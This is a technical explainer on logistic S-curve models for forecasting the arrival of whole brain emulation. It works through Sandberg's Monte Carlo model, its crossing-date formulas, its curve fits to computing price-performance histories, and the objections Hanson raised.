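# S-curve models for forecasting when whole brain emulation will arrive

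## What is being forecast, and why an S-curve

A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular brain that reproduces the brain's behaviour by implementing the same internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail. To build one, researchers would scan the structure of a brain, work out from the scan how its parts act on one another, and run the resulting model on a computer. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. Forecasts of when it might happen tend to start from the history of computing, because an emulation would need an enormous amount of computing power and records of the price of that power go back many decades.

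Some forecasters fit an S-shaped curve to the record, extend it into the future, and find the year when it reaches the level an emulation needs. The main example is a model that Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, described in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). "Monte Carlo" means that a computer draws every uncertain input at random, many thousands of times, and the spread of the results represents the forecaster's uncertainty.

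### What counts as an emulation

The usual definition comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce them.

They also define simulation and emulation strictly. A system has a state x, a rule f that takes the current state and any inputs to the next state, and a function g that turns the state into outputs. A second system, with its own rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs and starting state, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F matches f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. A model that gets the right outputs only because someone chose G cleverly is not an emulation.

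An emulation of a brain probably cannot meet the strict definition. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny errors in the starting state grow until the copy behaves differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done. For an individual brain, they would count the emulation as a success if it kept most of the person's memories and skills, and if its activity resembled that of the original brain more than that of any other.

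*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But a diary holds far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain, so when asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will most likely invent a plausible answer. A true emulation would either contain the memory trace or lack it, and its answer would reflect that.

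This distinction determines which computing estimate a forecaster should use. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), for instance, uses researcher Joe Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) per second. That is an estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's competence in a brain-like way. Copying one particular brain may well need far more, so a date based on Carlsmith's figure would be for matching the brain's competence rather than for whole brain emulation.

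### Levels of detail and their cost

The hope is to emulate a brain without modelling every atom, because at some level between atoms and whole brain regions the finer details stop mattering. Sandberg and Bostrom call this property scale separation. Computers have it, so one can reproduce a machine's logic without modelling the currents in its transistors. Turbulent fluids don't, so predicting their large-scale motion requires simulating the small scale too. Their roadmap concludes that emulation is infeasible if brains also lack scale separation.

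Where the cut-off lies, if it exists, is unknown, so the roadmap works with a ladder of eleven levels that it adapted from the neuroscientist John Fiala. The three coarsest treat modules, brain regions or whole populations of neurons as units. The finest, level 11, is quantum mechanics, for which the roadmap offers no computing estimate. Those in between look like this, each level also including everything in the rows above it:

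| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | Neurons, their connections, and when they fire | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages in small compartments of each neuron | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | 10²⁶ |
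| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins join into larger units | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell those units sit | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules | 10⁴³ |

The estimates are products of round numbers. At level 6, the roadmap assumes 10¹⁶ compartments with 100 metabolites each, or 10¹⁸ quantities to track. It also assumes 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second for each quantity, for a total of 10²⁵ operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom call the inputs quite debatable, and the arithmetic is inconsistent in places. For example, the entries for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the figure in the table. Errors of that size don't worry them much, because at the pace of progress they assumed, a factor of ten delays an emulation by only about five years.

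The choice of level matters much more. An informal poll at the 2007 workshop that preceded the roadmap produced a rough consensus for levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought that coarser models might be enough, and two suspected that levels 8 or 9 would be necessary, at least at first. Even the consensus range runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second, a factor of 10⁷, or roughly thirty-five years at the roadmap's pace. The range has not narrowed much since. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirement radically uncertain, because nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They put the theoretical peak of xAI's Colossus, an AI computing cluster with 100,000 chips, at over 10²⁰ operations per second, which is enough for level 4 but not level 5. That figure is for lower-precision arithmetic than scientific computing normally uses.

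A hardware forecast has two parts. The first is the requirement, C, which is the computing power needed to run one emulation in real time, and the second is a curve for how much computing power people will be able to buy.

### The logistic curve

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write it as a differential equation:

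y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y is the quantity that grows, and y′ is its speed of growth. The growth rate k is the rate at which y would grow exponentially if nothing held it back. L is the ceiling, which y approaches but never passes. The factor 1 − y/L is the fraction of L still left to grow into, and multiplying by it slows growth.

Early on, y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1, and the equation reduces to y′ ≈ ky, which is plain exponential growth. When y stands at 1% of the ceiling the brake takes away only a hundredth of the growth rate. At half the ceiling it takes away half, and at 90% it takes away nine-tenths. The absolute speed k(1 − y/L)y is greatest exactly at y = L/2, where it equals kL/4. That moment is the inflection point, t₀: before it the curve accelerates, after it the curve slows. Solving the equation gives

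y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

so that three numbers, k, L and t₀, fix the entire past and future of the curve.

The 2008 roadmap found that computing price-performance, the computing power one dollar buys, had grown tenfold about every 5.6 years, which corresponds to a k of about 0.41 per year. If a quantity with that k followed a logistic curve, it would take roughly eleven years to go from 1% of its ceiling to the inflection point. At the start of that period, its growth would still look exponential.

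Logistic curves suit processes in which growth feeds on itself until something runs short. Sandberg and colleagues mention the spread of technologies, epidemics, and populations that approach the limit of what their environment can support. Other S-curves, such as the Gompertz curve, slow differently, and a real process need not follow the logistic curve's linear factor, 1 − y/L. Forecasters must also choose what y measures. Sandberg's 2014 model applies the S-curve to the logarithm of computing price-performance, so the number of powers of ten levels off.

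### Why expect computing to level off

Barring new physics, exponential growth in computing must eventually slow. Bostrom points out in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, an essay from the late 1990s, that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains resources only as the cube of time. Exponential growth would eventually exceed that limit.

Sandberg cites more specific limits. Quantum mechanics caps a computer at about 10³³ operations per second for each joule of energy in it, and a related bound allows at most about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram of matter. A machine that used single atoms as bits might reach 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram. He therefore argues that any long extrapolation of Moore's law, by which he means the exponential growth of computing power per dollar, must include a slowdown.

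These physical limits don't help much in predicting where growth will slow. At 10⁴⁰ operations per second, one kilogram would provide ten billion times what level 9 requires in the table above. A single-bit operation is smaller than a floating-point operation, but the difference is nowhere near enough to close that gap. Any ceiling that blocks emulation will therefore be a lower one. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss some candidates, mainly heat. They cite a 2004 study in which DeBenedictis expected massively parallel machines built on existing technology trends to end up between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations per second. A ceiling in that range would allow level 4 but not level 5, at least on a single machine of that kind. Sandberg and Bostrom saw no strong reason for growth to stop when one technology runs out, since computing has changed its basic components many times. They thought it more likely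 that the economic feedback would weaken as factories become more expensive, demand falls, and buyers replace machines less often. The braking term in a logistic model describes this sort of process.

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the ceiling itself. In *Computing cost floor soon*, a reply to an early version of Sandberg's paper, he accepts that there are physical limits and that computing costs may fall more slowly. But he finds it "crazy implausible" that they should soon stop falling for good while artificial computing is still far more expensive than biological computing, which looks far from optimal. He also complains that the model never lets a project's budget grow.

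I think it fair to say that Hanson has the better of this exchange as far as the physics goes.

The limits Sandberg cites are per joule and per kilogram, but the model requires a limit per dollar. Sandberg acknowledges in an appendix that assuming a fixed minimum cost per operation is pessimistic, since a rich enough civilisation could afford vast resources. There is therefore a good case that growth will slow, but only a weak one for where it will slow, so the height of the ceiling has to be estimated by fitting the curve to past data.

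### Where the model came from

The roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Sandberg credits one participant, the philosopher Toby Ord, with the idea behind the method, which was to plot what will be available in each future year, mark what an emulation requires, and take the point where the two meet as the earliest possible date. The roadmap used a plain exponential, on the assumption that Moore's law would continue unchanged, and gave a separate date for each level of detail. In 2014 Sandberg replaced the exponential with an S-curve, let the level of detail vary at random, and added scanning and neuroscience as further requirements.

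His paper exists in three versions, and people cite results from more than one. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 used the economist William Nordhaus's history of computing performance. Version 1.2 switched to data Koh and Magee published in 2006, and added estimates of energy use and a comparison with purely exponential fits. Because the versions differ, Hanson quotes a median date of 2059, while version 1.2 gives 2064.

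### The four conditions

In Sandberg's model an emulation arrives, at the earliest, when all of the following hold:

1. There is enough computing power to run a model of the brain at the necessary level of detail.
2. Some project has the budget to buy that much computing power.
3. Some scanning technology can capture at least one human brain at that level of detail.
4. Neuroscientists understand enough to turn the scan into a running model.

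The hardware is ready once computing price-performance multiplied by the budget reaches C. An emulation that runs slower than real time would need proportionally less computing power, but the model leaves out this possibility. The model also counts only processing, because it assumes that sufficient memory will be available years earlier. That assumption has become less plausible, since the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains are now memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed of those links has grown only 1.4-fold.

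Scanning and neuroscience are separate requirements because a scan alone is not enough to run an emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo, compares the scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, which are useless without the rules by which neurons compute. The understanding Sandberg and Bostrom have in mind is fairly modest. Builders would need to know how the parts respond to one another, but not how those responses produce intelligence. Even that much is still missing, since Zanichelli and colleagues list inferring a neuron's function from its structure as an unsolved problem.

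*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2014) lists a simulated body and environment as a separate requirement. Sandberg's four conditions omit it, but this makes little difference to the computing power needed. The 2008 roadmap estimated that simulating a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of what level 4 requires.

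Sandberg fits an S-curve only to the growth of computing power. He draws the budget at random from between a million and a billion dollars, and the dates for scanning and neuroscience from probability distributions he chose by judgement. Computing had decades of price and performance data to fit, but nobody had scanned a whole human brain at the necessary resolution or turned such a scan into a working model, so there was no comparable data for those two steps.

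## How a curve is turned into an arrival date

Sandberg sets the hardware date at the intersection between the computing power a project can afford and the requirement, C. He adds "if it exists" because a curve with a ceiling may never reach C.

### Crossing an ordinary S-curve

Suppose to begin with that the project's budget is fixed, and that the computing power it buys, y, follows a logistic curve with ceiling L, growth rate k and inflection point t₀. The crossing date is the time at which y equals C:

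C = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Rearranging gives e^(−k(t − t₀)) = (L − C)/C. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives the crossing date, t*:

t* = t₀ + (1/k) ln(C / (L − C))

If C is half of L, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the crossing falls exactly on the inflection point. Larger requirements give later dates, and as C approaches L, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the date moves later without limit. If C equals L, the formula divides by zero, and if C is larger, it requires the logarithm of a negative number. In both cases the equation has no solution, and the model predicts that emulation never arrives.

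To see how much the ceiling delays a crossing that does happen, compare the curve with the exponential that matches its early growth, L·e^(k(t − t₀)). That exponential reaches C at t₀ + (1/k) ln(C/L). Subtracting this from t* leaves

delay = (1/k) ln(1 / (1 − C/L))

The table gives the delay in doubling times and in years. The figures in years assume tenfold growth every 5.6 years, the historical rate for computing price-performance, which corresponds to the k of 0.41 mentioned earlier.

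| C as a share of L | Delay in doubling times | Delay at tenfold per 5.6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 9 days |
| 10% | 0.15 | 3 months |
| 50% | 1 | 1.7 years |
| 90% | 3.3 | 5.6 years |
| 99% | 6.6 | 11 years |
| 99.9% | 10 | 17 years |

These delays are small for a forecast that runs over many decades, and the larger ones are unlikely because they require a ceiling just above C. Suppose a forecaster knows C and the early growth, but thinks the ceiling, L, could lie anywhere in a range of ten orders of magnitude around C, with every order equally likely. The delay exceeds one doubling time only if L lies between C and 2C. That window is 0.3 of an order of magnitude wide, so the chance is 3%. The chance of a delay longer than 6.6 doubling times is about 0.04%. The ceiling of an ordinary S-curve therefore mainly determines whether the curve reaches C, and seldom changes the date by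 much.

Sometimes the forecaster knows the ceiling in advance. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) fits an exponential and a logistic curve to the number of battery electric cars, and sets the logistic ceiling at the size of the whole passenger-car fleet, a limit that has no equivalent in computing. If both curves have the same early growth, the logistic curve reaches half the fleet one doubling time later than the exponential.

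The exact delay also depends on the shape of the brake. Sandberg and colleagues replace the logistic factor 1 − y/L with a general function H(y), which is 1 when y is tiny and falls to 0 at the ceiling. The time needed to grow from one level to another is then the integral of 1/(k·H(y)·y) between them, and the delay against the matching exponential is

delay = (1/k) ∫₀^C (1/H(y) − 1) dy/y

For the logistic curve, this gives the formula above. In one of their examples, H stays at 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, then falls as 2 − 2y/L. Any requirement up to half the ceiling then has no delay, and a requirement at 99% of the ceiling has a delay of 2.3 doubling times, compared with 6.6 for the logistic curve.

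### When the logarithm levels off

The result changes if the logarithm of price-performance follows the S-curve, as it does in Sandberg's model. Write M for price-performance. An S-curve in the logarithm has the form

log₁₀ M(t) = b + A / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where b is a floor and A is the number of orders of magnitude between the floor and the ceiling. Here k is no longer the growth rate of M. Instead, M grows fastest at t₀, by kA/4 orders of magnitude per year, and more slowly both before and after.

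An invented example shows what this does to the dates:

log₁₀ M(t) = −8 + 20 / (1 + e^(−0.05(t − 2010)))

The logarithm of M has a floor of −8 and a ceiling of 12, so M can never exceed 10¹² units. In 2010 the logarithm is 2, halfway between these limits, and M is growing by 0.25 orders of magnitude per year, or tenfold every four years. That rate falls from then on, although M is still ten orders of magnitude below its ceiling. An ordinary S-curve at the same distance from its ceiling would have lost only one ten-billionth of its growth rate.

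If c is the logarithm of the price-performance that an emulation needs, the crossing date is

t* = t₀ + (1/k) ln((c − b) / (b + A − c))

For a target of 8, the fraction is 16/4, or 4. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, which divided by 0.05 gives 27.7 years, so M reaches the target around 2038. If M had kept growing at its 2010 rate, it would have reached the target in 2034. The next table shows the same calculation for other targets and adds an ordinary S-curve with the same ceiling, 2010 level and 2010 growth rate.

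| Target (log₁₀ M) | Constant growth | Ordinary S-curve | S-curve in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2022 | 2022 | 2022 |
| 8 | 2034 | 2034 | 2038 |
| 11 | 2046 | 2046 | 2069 |
| 11.9 | 2050 | 2052 | 2116 |
| 12 | 2050 | never | never |

The ordinary S-curve reaches a target of 11, one order of magnitude below the ceiling, about two months later than constant growth does. The S-curve in the logarithm reaches it 23 years later than constant growth. On that curve, M by then takes about 21 years to grow tenfold, up from four.

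The cause is how fast each curve closes its remaining gap to the ceiling. Near the top of an ordinary S-curve, the gap shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1/k years, which is 1.7 years for growth of tenfold every four years. On the S-curve in the logarithm, the gap measured in orders of magnitude also shrinks by a factor of e every 1/k years, but 1/k is now 20 years. For this second curve, 1/k equals A/(4g), where A is the number of orders of magnitude the curve spans and g is its peak growth in orders of magnitude per year. With the same peak growth, a curve that spans more orders of magnitude takes longer to level off.

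This also makes the height of the ceiling important for the date. If the ceiling in the example were a hundred times higher, at 14, with the same level and growth rate in 2010, the curve would be −10 + 24/(1 + e^(−(t − 2010)/24)). It would reach the target of 11 in 2057 instead of 2069. On the ordinary S-curve, the same change brings the date forward by only about two months.

*Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* fits an ordinary logistic S-curve to the number of electric cars. It compares the logarithm of the curve with the logarithm of the data because it assumes that measurement errors are proportional to the number of cars. This method is easy to confuse with fitting an S-curve in the logarithm, but here the number of cars itself follows the S-curve, so growth stays close to exponential until electric cars make up a noticeable share of the fleet.

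For the cars, the brake is the factor 1 − y/L, the share of the fleet that is not yet electric. As it shrinks, there are fewer cars left to replace. An S-curve in the logarithm has no such population to use up. Its brake depends on the share of orders of magnitude still to come, and it is hard to name a mechanism that would work this way. The best case for using it on computing is that it can describe a gradual slowdown. If progress slows for the economic reasons that Sandberg and Bostrom give, growth would probably weaken over decades, whereas an ordinary S-curve keeps almost its full growth rate until the last few doublings. But this argument supports gradual slowing in general, not the specific logistic form on which the late dates in the table depend.

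### From one crossing to a distribution

So far each calculation has used one curve and one target. A Monte Carlo model runs many scenarios, each with its own requirement, budget and curve. For each scenario, the formula gives a hardware date if the price-performance the project needs is below the curve's ceiling, and otherwise the model records "never".

If the invented curve is held fixed and only the target varies, with every value between 6 and 16 equally likely, the curve never reaches the target in 40% of scenarios, because its ceiling is 12. Among the scenarios where it does, a tenth have crossed by 2030, half by 2045 and nine-tenths by 2080, and the last hundredth cross after 2126. The targets are evenly spread, but the gap between dates grows from 15 years (2030 to 2045) to 35 years (2045 to 2080) because the curve flattens, so equal steps in the target take longer and longer.

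With the same ceiling, the ordinary S-curve also never reaches the target in the same 40% of scenarios, but very few of the others reach it late. Of the scenarios that succeed, half do so by 2038, 90% by 2048 and 99% by 2053. With constant growth and no ceiling, every target in the range is reached between 2026 and 2066.

For the S-curve in the logarithm, the length of the tail follows from the crossing formula. Headroom is the distance between the ceiling and the target, in orders of magnitude. The curve crosses the target after year t only if the headroom is smaller than A/(1 + e^(k(t − t₀))), the curve's remaining distance to the ceiling in that year. Long after the inflection point, this distance shrinks by a factor of e every 1/k years. If small values of headroom are about equally likely, the share of scenarios in which the crossing is still to come shrinks at the same rate. In the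 example, that share halves about every 14 years, compared with every 1.2 years on the ordinary S-curve.

Headroom of zero or less gives "never". A tiny change in the ceiling or the requirement can therefore move a scenario between the late tail of the distribution and the lump at "never". Sandberg finds such a tail in his results and attributes it to cases where the requirements are "just barely achieved by the fitted logistic function". When a model like this gives a date in the 2200s, price-performance has almost stopped improving and the requirement lies just below the ceiling, so the date shouldn't be taken as evidence of slow but steady progress.

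Drawing the ceiling at random as well makes the headroom vary more, which can raise the share of "never" even if the average headroom stays the same. Suppose the headroom follows a normal distribution with a mean of three orders of magnitude. With a standard deviation of four, it is negative in 23% of scenarios. With a standard deviation of six, it is negative in 31%. So a large "never" share may mean that the forecaster has good reason to expect a low ceiling, or only that they know little about both the ceiling and the requirement.

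Random growth rates also lengthen the tail, because the slowest curves come to dominate it. If two groups of scenarios differ only in 1/k, which is 20 years in one and 40 in the other, the slower curves still have a gap about eleven times as large to close a century after the inflection point. Most of the remaining crossings therefore come from the slower group. Early dates have more varied causes. Sandberg notes that emulation may arrive early because a crude level of detail is enough, because a project is fast or well funded, or because of luck with Moore's law, while later arrivals more often involve an emulation that needs a great deal of computing.

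The complete model then takes the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates as the arrival date. Sandberg assumes that the scanning and neuroscience problems can be solved, so those two always get a date. In about 20% of his scenarios, emulation never arrives because hardware doesn't get one. That figure leaves out the possibility that brains cannot be emulated at all, and he doesn't try to estimate its probability.

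### What a larger budget does

With a budget of B, the hardware is ready when M(t)·B reaches C. In logarithms, the target for price-performance is

c = log₁₀ C − log₁₀ B

and every tenfold increase in the budget lowers it by one. A thousandfold increase lowers it by three, which is worth about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. While growth is steady, the crossing therefore comes about ten doubling times earlier. That is 12 years if price-performance grows tenfold every four years, and 17 years if it takes 5.6.

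Once growth has slowed, the same proportional increase in budget brings the arrival date forward by more years. In the invented example, a project that needs a price-performance of 10¹¹ reaches it in 2069. With a thousand times the budget, it needs only 10⁸, which it reaches in 2038, 31 years earlier. A project that needs 10¹² would never succeed, but with a thousand times the budget it would need only 10⁹ and would succeed in 2045. A larger budget raises the ceiling on what a project can buy, so a scenario that ends in "never" for a small project may still give a date for a larger one.

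Each of Sandberg's scenarios holds the requirement fixed and, as Hanson complained, the budget too. If the budget grew without limit, "never" would no longer be a possible result, but the arrival date could be too distant to be useful. For example, if price-performance stopped improving a thousandfold short of what the project needs and the budget grew by 3% a year, closing the gap would take about 230 years. A more efficient way of running the emulation would also narrow the gap, because halving the requirement, C, has the same effect as doubling the budget, B.

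Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on biological anchors forecasts AI rather than emulation, but its method is much the same. It compares a range of computing requirements with a curve for how much computing a project will be able to afford. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts, explains that this curve is the product of three factors (the price of computing, spending and algorithmic progress), each of which follows a logistic curve. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation, the price halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude, which would take fifty years at a constant pace. Spending doubles every two years after 2025, up to a cap of 1% of the GDP of the largest country. The cap rises over time because the forecast assumes that GDP grows by about 3% a year.

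Because the three factors multiply, their logarithms add, and affordable computing keeps growing as long as any one of them does. The median requirements in Cotra's report range from about 10²⁸ to about 10⁴¹ operations in total to train an AI system. The resulting probability that a project can afford enough computing rises from 8% by 2030 to 47% by 2050, then more slowly to 78% by 2100. The remaining 22% covers later dates and "never".

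## Fitting the curve to the history of computing

Sandberg fitted his S-curve to two histories of computing, Nordhaus's and Koh and Magee's, which share much of their data. In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) followed the cost of calculation from clerks with pencils to personal computers and found that performance had grown by an average of 55% a year since 1940. In a revision, Nordhaus (2002) listed 187 devices and put the average closer to 50%. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a review of such datasets, both histories draw heavily on machines catalogued by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

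Progress in these records is uneven. Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War. Growth then jumped, ran below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, and reached about 80% a year after 1980. The forecast depends heavily on how a curve fits that speed-up.

### Resampling the record

For each scenario, Sandberg's program does three things:

1. It draws N machines at random from the N in the dataset, putting each one back before the next draw.
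2. It fits an S-curve to the machines it drew.
3. It extends that curve into the future and uses it as the scenario's path for computing price-performance.

Because the program puts each machine back, some machines appear two or three times in a sample and about 37% don't appear. The fitted curve therefore differs from one sample to the next, and the curves from many samples spread out.

Drawing with replacement is called the bootstrap, though Sandberg relates this procedure to the jackknife. The jackknife leaves out one data point at a time, so N machines give only N fits, all nearly identical, and a statistician has to scale up their spread to estimate the uncertainty. Without this scaling, jackknife fits would have made Sandberg's fan of curves far too narrow. The bootstrap needs no such correction, so the wrong name doesn't affect the results.

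The width of the fan reflects sampling variation, or how much the curve depends on which machines happened to get into the record. It can't show whether an S-curve is the right shape, because every sample is fitted with the same formula. For example, the 2008 roadmap's plain exponential fit gave tenfold growth in price-performance every 5.6 years, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years. Yet in the most recent part of the same data, price-performance was growing tenfold every 3.5 years. The interval was narrow because the long-run average was well determined, but that average was a poor guide to the current rate.

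The bootstrap also misses correlated errors. It treats each machine as independent evidence, but Nordhaus had to chain together several measures of performance. He used addition time for the earliest devices, a formula by Kenneth Knight of RAND for machines up to about 1975, and benchmark programs for later ones. If the conversion between two of these measures is off by a factor of ten, all the machines on one side of it shift together. Every bootstrap sample then contains the same error, so the error doesn't widen the fan of curves.

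### The shape of the fitted curve

Sandberg remarks that fits with the constant c₃ close to zero appear as straight lines on his logarithmic plot. This suggests that he used an S-curve in the logarithm, with c₃ as the constant k in the formula given earlier. If k shrinks while the curve spans more orders of magnitude, its middle approaches a straight line. The remark alone doesn't prove this, because c₃ might instead stand for one divided by the ceiling in an ordinary S-curve, and setting that to zero would also give a straight line.

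Sandberg's results are better evidence. On a logarithmic plot, an ordinary S-curve starts out straight and then bends downwards. If it were fitted to a record whose growth rate rises, the best fit it could give would be a straight line, and its arrival dates would be no earlier than those from a pure exponential. But Sandberg's S-curves give a median date about fifty years earlier than his exponentials, so they must be able to steepen on that plot, as an S-curve in the logarithm does before its inflection point.

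This choice has a large effect on the forecast. The fit treats the slow progress before the war and the faster progress after it as the lower half of an S. Because a logistic curve is symmetrical, the fit then predicts a future slowdown that mirrors the past speed-up, without using any information about transistors, heat or chip factories.

### Where the curves end up

By 2100 nearly all the curves have levelled off considerably. Sandberg reports that year's price-performance in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) per dollar for the Koh and Magee data, and in millions of standard operations per second (MSOPS) per dollar for the Nordhaus data. Nordhaus considered the two units roughly equivalent.

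| Dataset | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee (MIPS per dollar) | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 3.0 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Nordhaus (MSOPS per dollar) | 77,000 | 6.4 × 10⁸ | 4.9 × 10¹⁸ |

The medians differ by a factor of about a trillion, and each lies outside the other dataset's 90% interval. Because the two datasets overlap so much, this is strong evidence that the intervals are too narrow, even though one of them spans 37 orders of magnitude.

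In 2100, a billion dollars would buy about 6 × 10²³ operations per second at the Nordhaus median, enough for level 5 (electrophysiology) emulation but not level 6. At the Koh and Magee median, it would buy about 8 × 10³⁵, more than enough for level 9. Sandberg notes that progress sped up after 2000, and this probably explains part of the difference, because Nordhaus's 2001 data end too early to include the speedup. If growth is still accelerating at the end of the data, the fitted curve has a later inflection point and a much higher ceiling.

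Some of the highest curves are physically impossible. At 3.0 × 10⁴⁶ MIPS, one dollar would buy 3 × 10⁵² operations per second. Even at one bit per operation, the limit of 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram means that the dollar would have to buy 300 kilograms of matter, all computing as fast as quantum mechanics allows. So at least 5% of the scenarios exceed the kind of physical limit that Sandberg gives as his reason for including a ceiling. This hardly affects the arrival dates, because such a curve exceeds every requirement long before it gets that high, but it does inflate the number of emulations that a late breakthrough would make possible.

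### Why the curve without a ceiling climbs more slowly

In an appendix, Sandberg replaces the S-curve with a pure exponential, which has no ceiling. This moves the median date for emulation from 2064 to 2115, although one might expect removing the ceiling to make it earlier.

A pure exponential has a single growth rate, so it must average over the whole record. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended the Koh and Magee data to 2014, according to AI Impacts. Price-performance in that series rose by about 2.4 orders of magnitude in the 48 years before 1940 and by 14.2 in the 74 years after. The average over both periods was 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, but between 2000 and 2014 the rate was 0.25. Over fifty years, the difference between those two rates adds up to nearly six orders of magnitude.

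The exponential also starts from too low a level. A straight line through points that curve upwards passes below the points at both ends, so it underestimates the newest machines as well as their rate of improvement.

Sandberg calls the exponential "far more conservative about hardware improvement". But it isn't a very informative test of the ceiling, because it removes both the ceiling and the curve's ability to speed up. An exponential fitted only to machines built since 1980 would come closer to isolating the ceiling's effect.

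### Hanson's objection and Sandberg's replies

Robin Hanson objected to the model on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He was looking at the Nordhaus curves, which he read as approaching a permanent cost floor by about 2040, and he complained that Sandberg didn't say how often this floor made emulation impossible. Version 1.2 reports that it did so in 51% of scenarios with those data, compared with 20% with Koh and Magee's.

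A commenter on Overcoming Bias replied that Hanson was wrong to compare the cost of biological and artificial computing in general. The commenter argued that a detailed emulation might always cost more to run than a brain, because it has to calculate what proteins do, while a brain just uses them.

Sandberg's numbers support the commenter's point. At the Nordhaus median for 2100, a dollar buys 6.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Carlsmith's estimate for matching the brain's competence is 10¹⁵, which would cost less than two dollars. Even at the 5th percentile, it would cost about $13,000. So even in a scenario where emulation never arrives, artificial thinking could be very cheap, as long as it doesn't require a detailed copy of a brain.

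Letting the budget grow, as Hanson wanted, would help only slowly. At 3% a year, the budget would be about 13 times as large in 2100 as in 2014. It would take about 230 years to grow a thousandfold, which is the range Sandberg's random budgets already cover.

A decision to spend far more would have a bigger effect than gradual economic growth. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in 2025 dollars. If an emulation project could somehow get all the money spent in that last quarter, it would have sixty times Sandberg's largest budget of a billion dollars. A budget growing 3% a year would take almost 140 years to increase that much. Capping the budget therefore seems a more serious weakness than leaving out economic growth.

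In the comments, someone suggested replacing the S-curve with a piecewise exponential, which grows at a constant rate within each period and bends where the rate changes. It would have one rate before 1940, a faster one afterwards, and a future rate drawn from a probability distribution. Sandberg tried piecewise exponentials and found that a bend placed after the end of the data can go in any direction without making the fit worse. The best option was to assume that the latest rate continues forever, which he found unsatisfactory. He repeats the point in his paper and adds that a free choice of breakpoints allows nearly any rate of progress.

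This is a sound objection to *fitting* a future bend, but it applies to the S-curve too. The S-curve's ceiling also lies beyond the data, and the logistic formula determines the bend instead of the forecaster. The commenter also proposed drawing the third rate from an assumed distribution, not fitting it, and Sandberg already handles scanning and neuroscience this way.

Sandberg suggested asking experts about the upper limits of computation and using their answers as the distribution for the S-curve's ceiling, but version 1.2 kept the fitted ceiling. He wasn't sure how far to trust such opinions, but he already relied on the 2007 workshop for the level of detail. Expert ceilings could have ruled out the physically impossible scenarios, and would have made it clear to readers that the ceiling was a judgement.

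### Price-performance since 2014

Sandberg wrote that the model should be recalibrated with newer processor data. More than a decade of such data now exists, though no single series continues the one he used.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends Nordhaus's approach to 2022. It matches benchmark scores for ordinary processors (CPUs) to chip prices and fits a piecewise exponential with bends in 2005 and 2015. The first bend marks the end of Dennard scaling, which had let engineers put more transistors on a chip without increasing its power consumption. The paper fits a similar curve to graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and now run most AI systems. Its tables label the results as percentages, but the figures are changes in base-10 logarithms, so "8.1" means 0.081 orders of magnitude a year, or about 21%.

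| Hardware | Period | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee data, extended (AI Impacts) | 2000–2014 | 0.25 | 4 |
| CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2005–2015 | 0.090 | 11 |
| CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2015–2022 | 0.014 | 71 |
| GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2006–2015 | 0.142 | 7 |
| GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2015–2022 | 0.081 | 12 |
| AI chips (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 0.17 | 6 |

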